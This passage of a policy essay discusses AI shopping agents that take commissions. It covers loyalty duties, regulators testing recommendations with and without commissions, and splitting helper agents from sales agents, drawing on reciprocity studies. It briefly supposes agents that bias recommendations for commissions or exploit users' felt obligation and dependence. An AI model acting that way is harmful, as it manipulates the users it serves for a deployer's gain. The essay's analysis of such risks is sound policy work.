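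Such a duty suits an agent that a person has chosen to act for them. It makes less sense for a shop's own sales agent, which nobody expects to recommend a competitor. Lawmakers would have to decide which of the two a general-purpose assistant resembles when it takes commissions. Deployers that lost their commissions would also want to charge for the agent another way. Users who never felt obliged to repay a favour would then lose a free service that more grateful users had been paying for.

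Enforcing a loyalty requirement would take more than simulated farewells. A regulator could give an agent the same request many times, with and without a commission attached, and compare its recommendations, but only if the company let the regulator see and change the commissions. The requirement would also have to define loyalty, because people may well want a chatbot that always takes their side, and an agent that serves their wishes could still leave them more dependent on it.

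A simpler design rule would be to have one agent help users and another sell to them. Fogg and Nass's participants worked harder for a computer that had helped them than for an identical one that hadn't, so users may feel little pressure to say yes to a sales agent that hasn't helped them. In Japan, where Takeuchi and Katagiri found that reciprocity towards computers is group-oriented, the sales agent might also need a different logo so that users don't see the two agents as one group.
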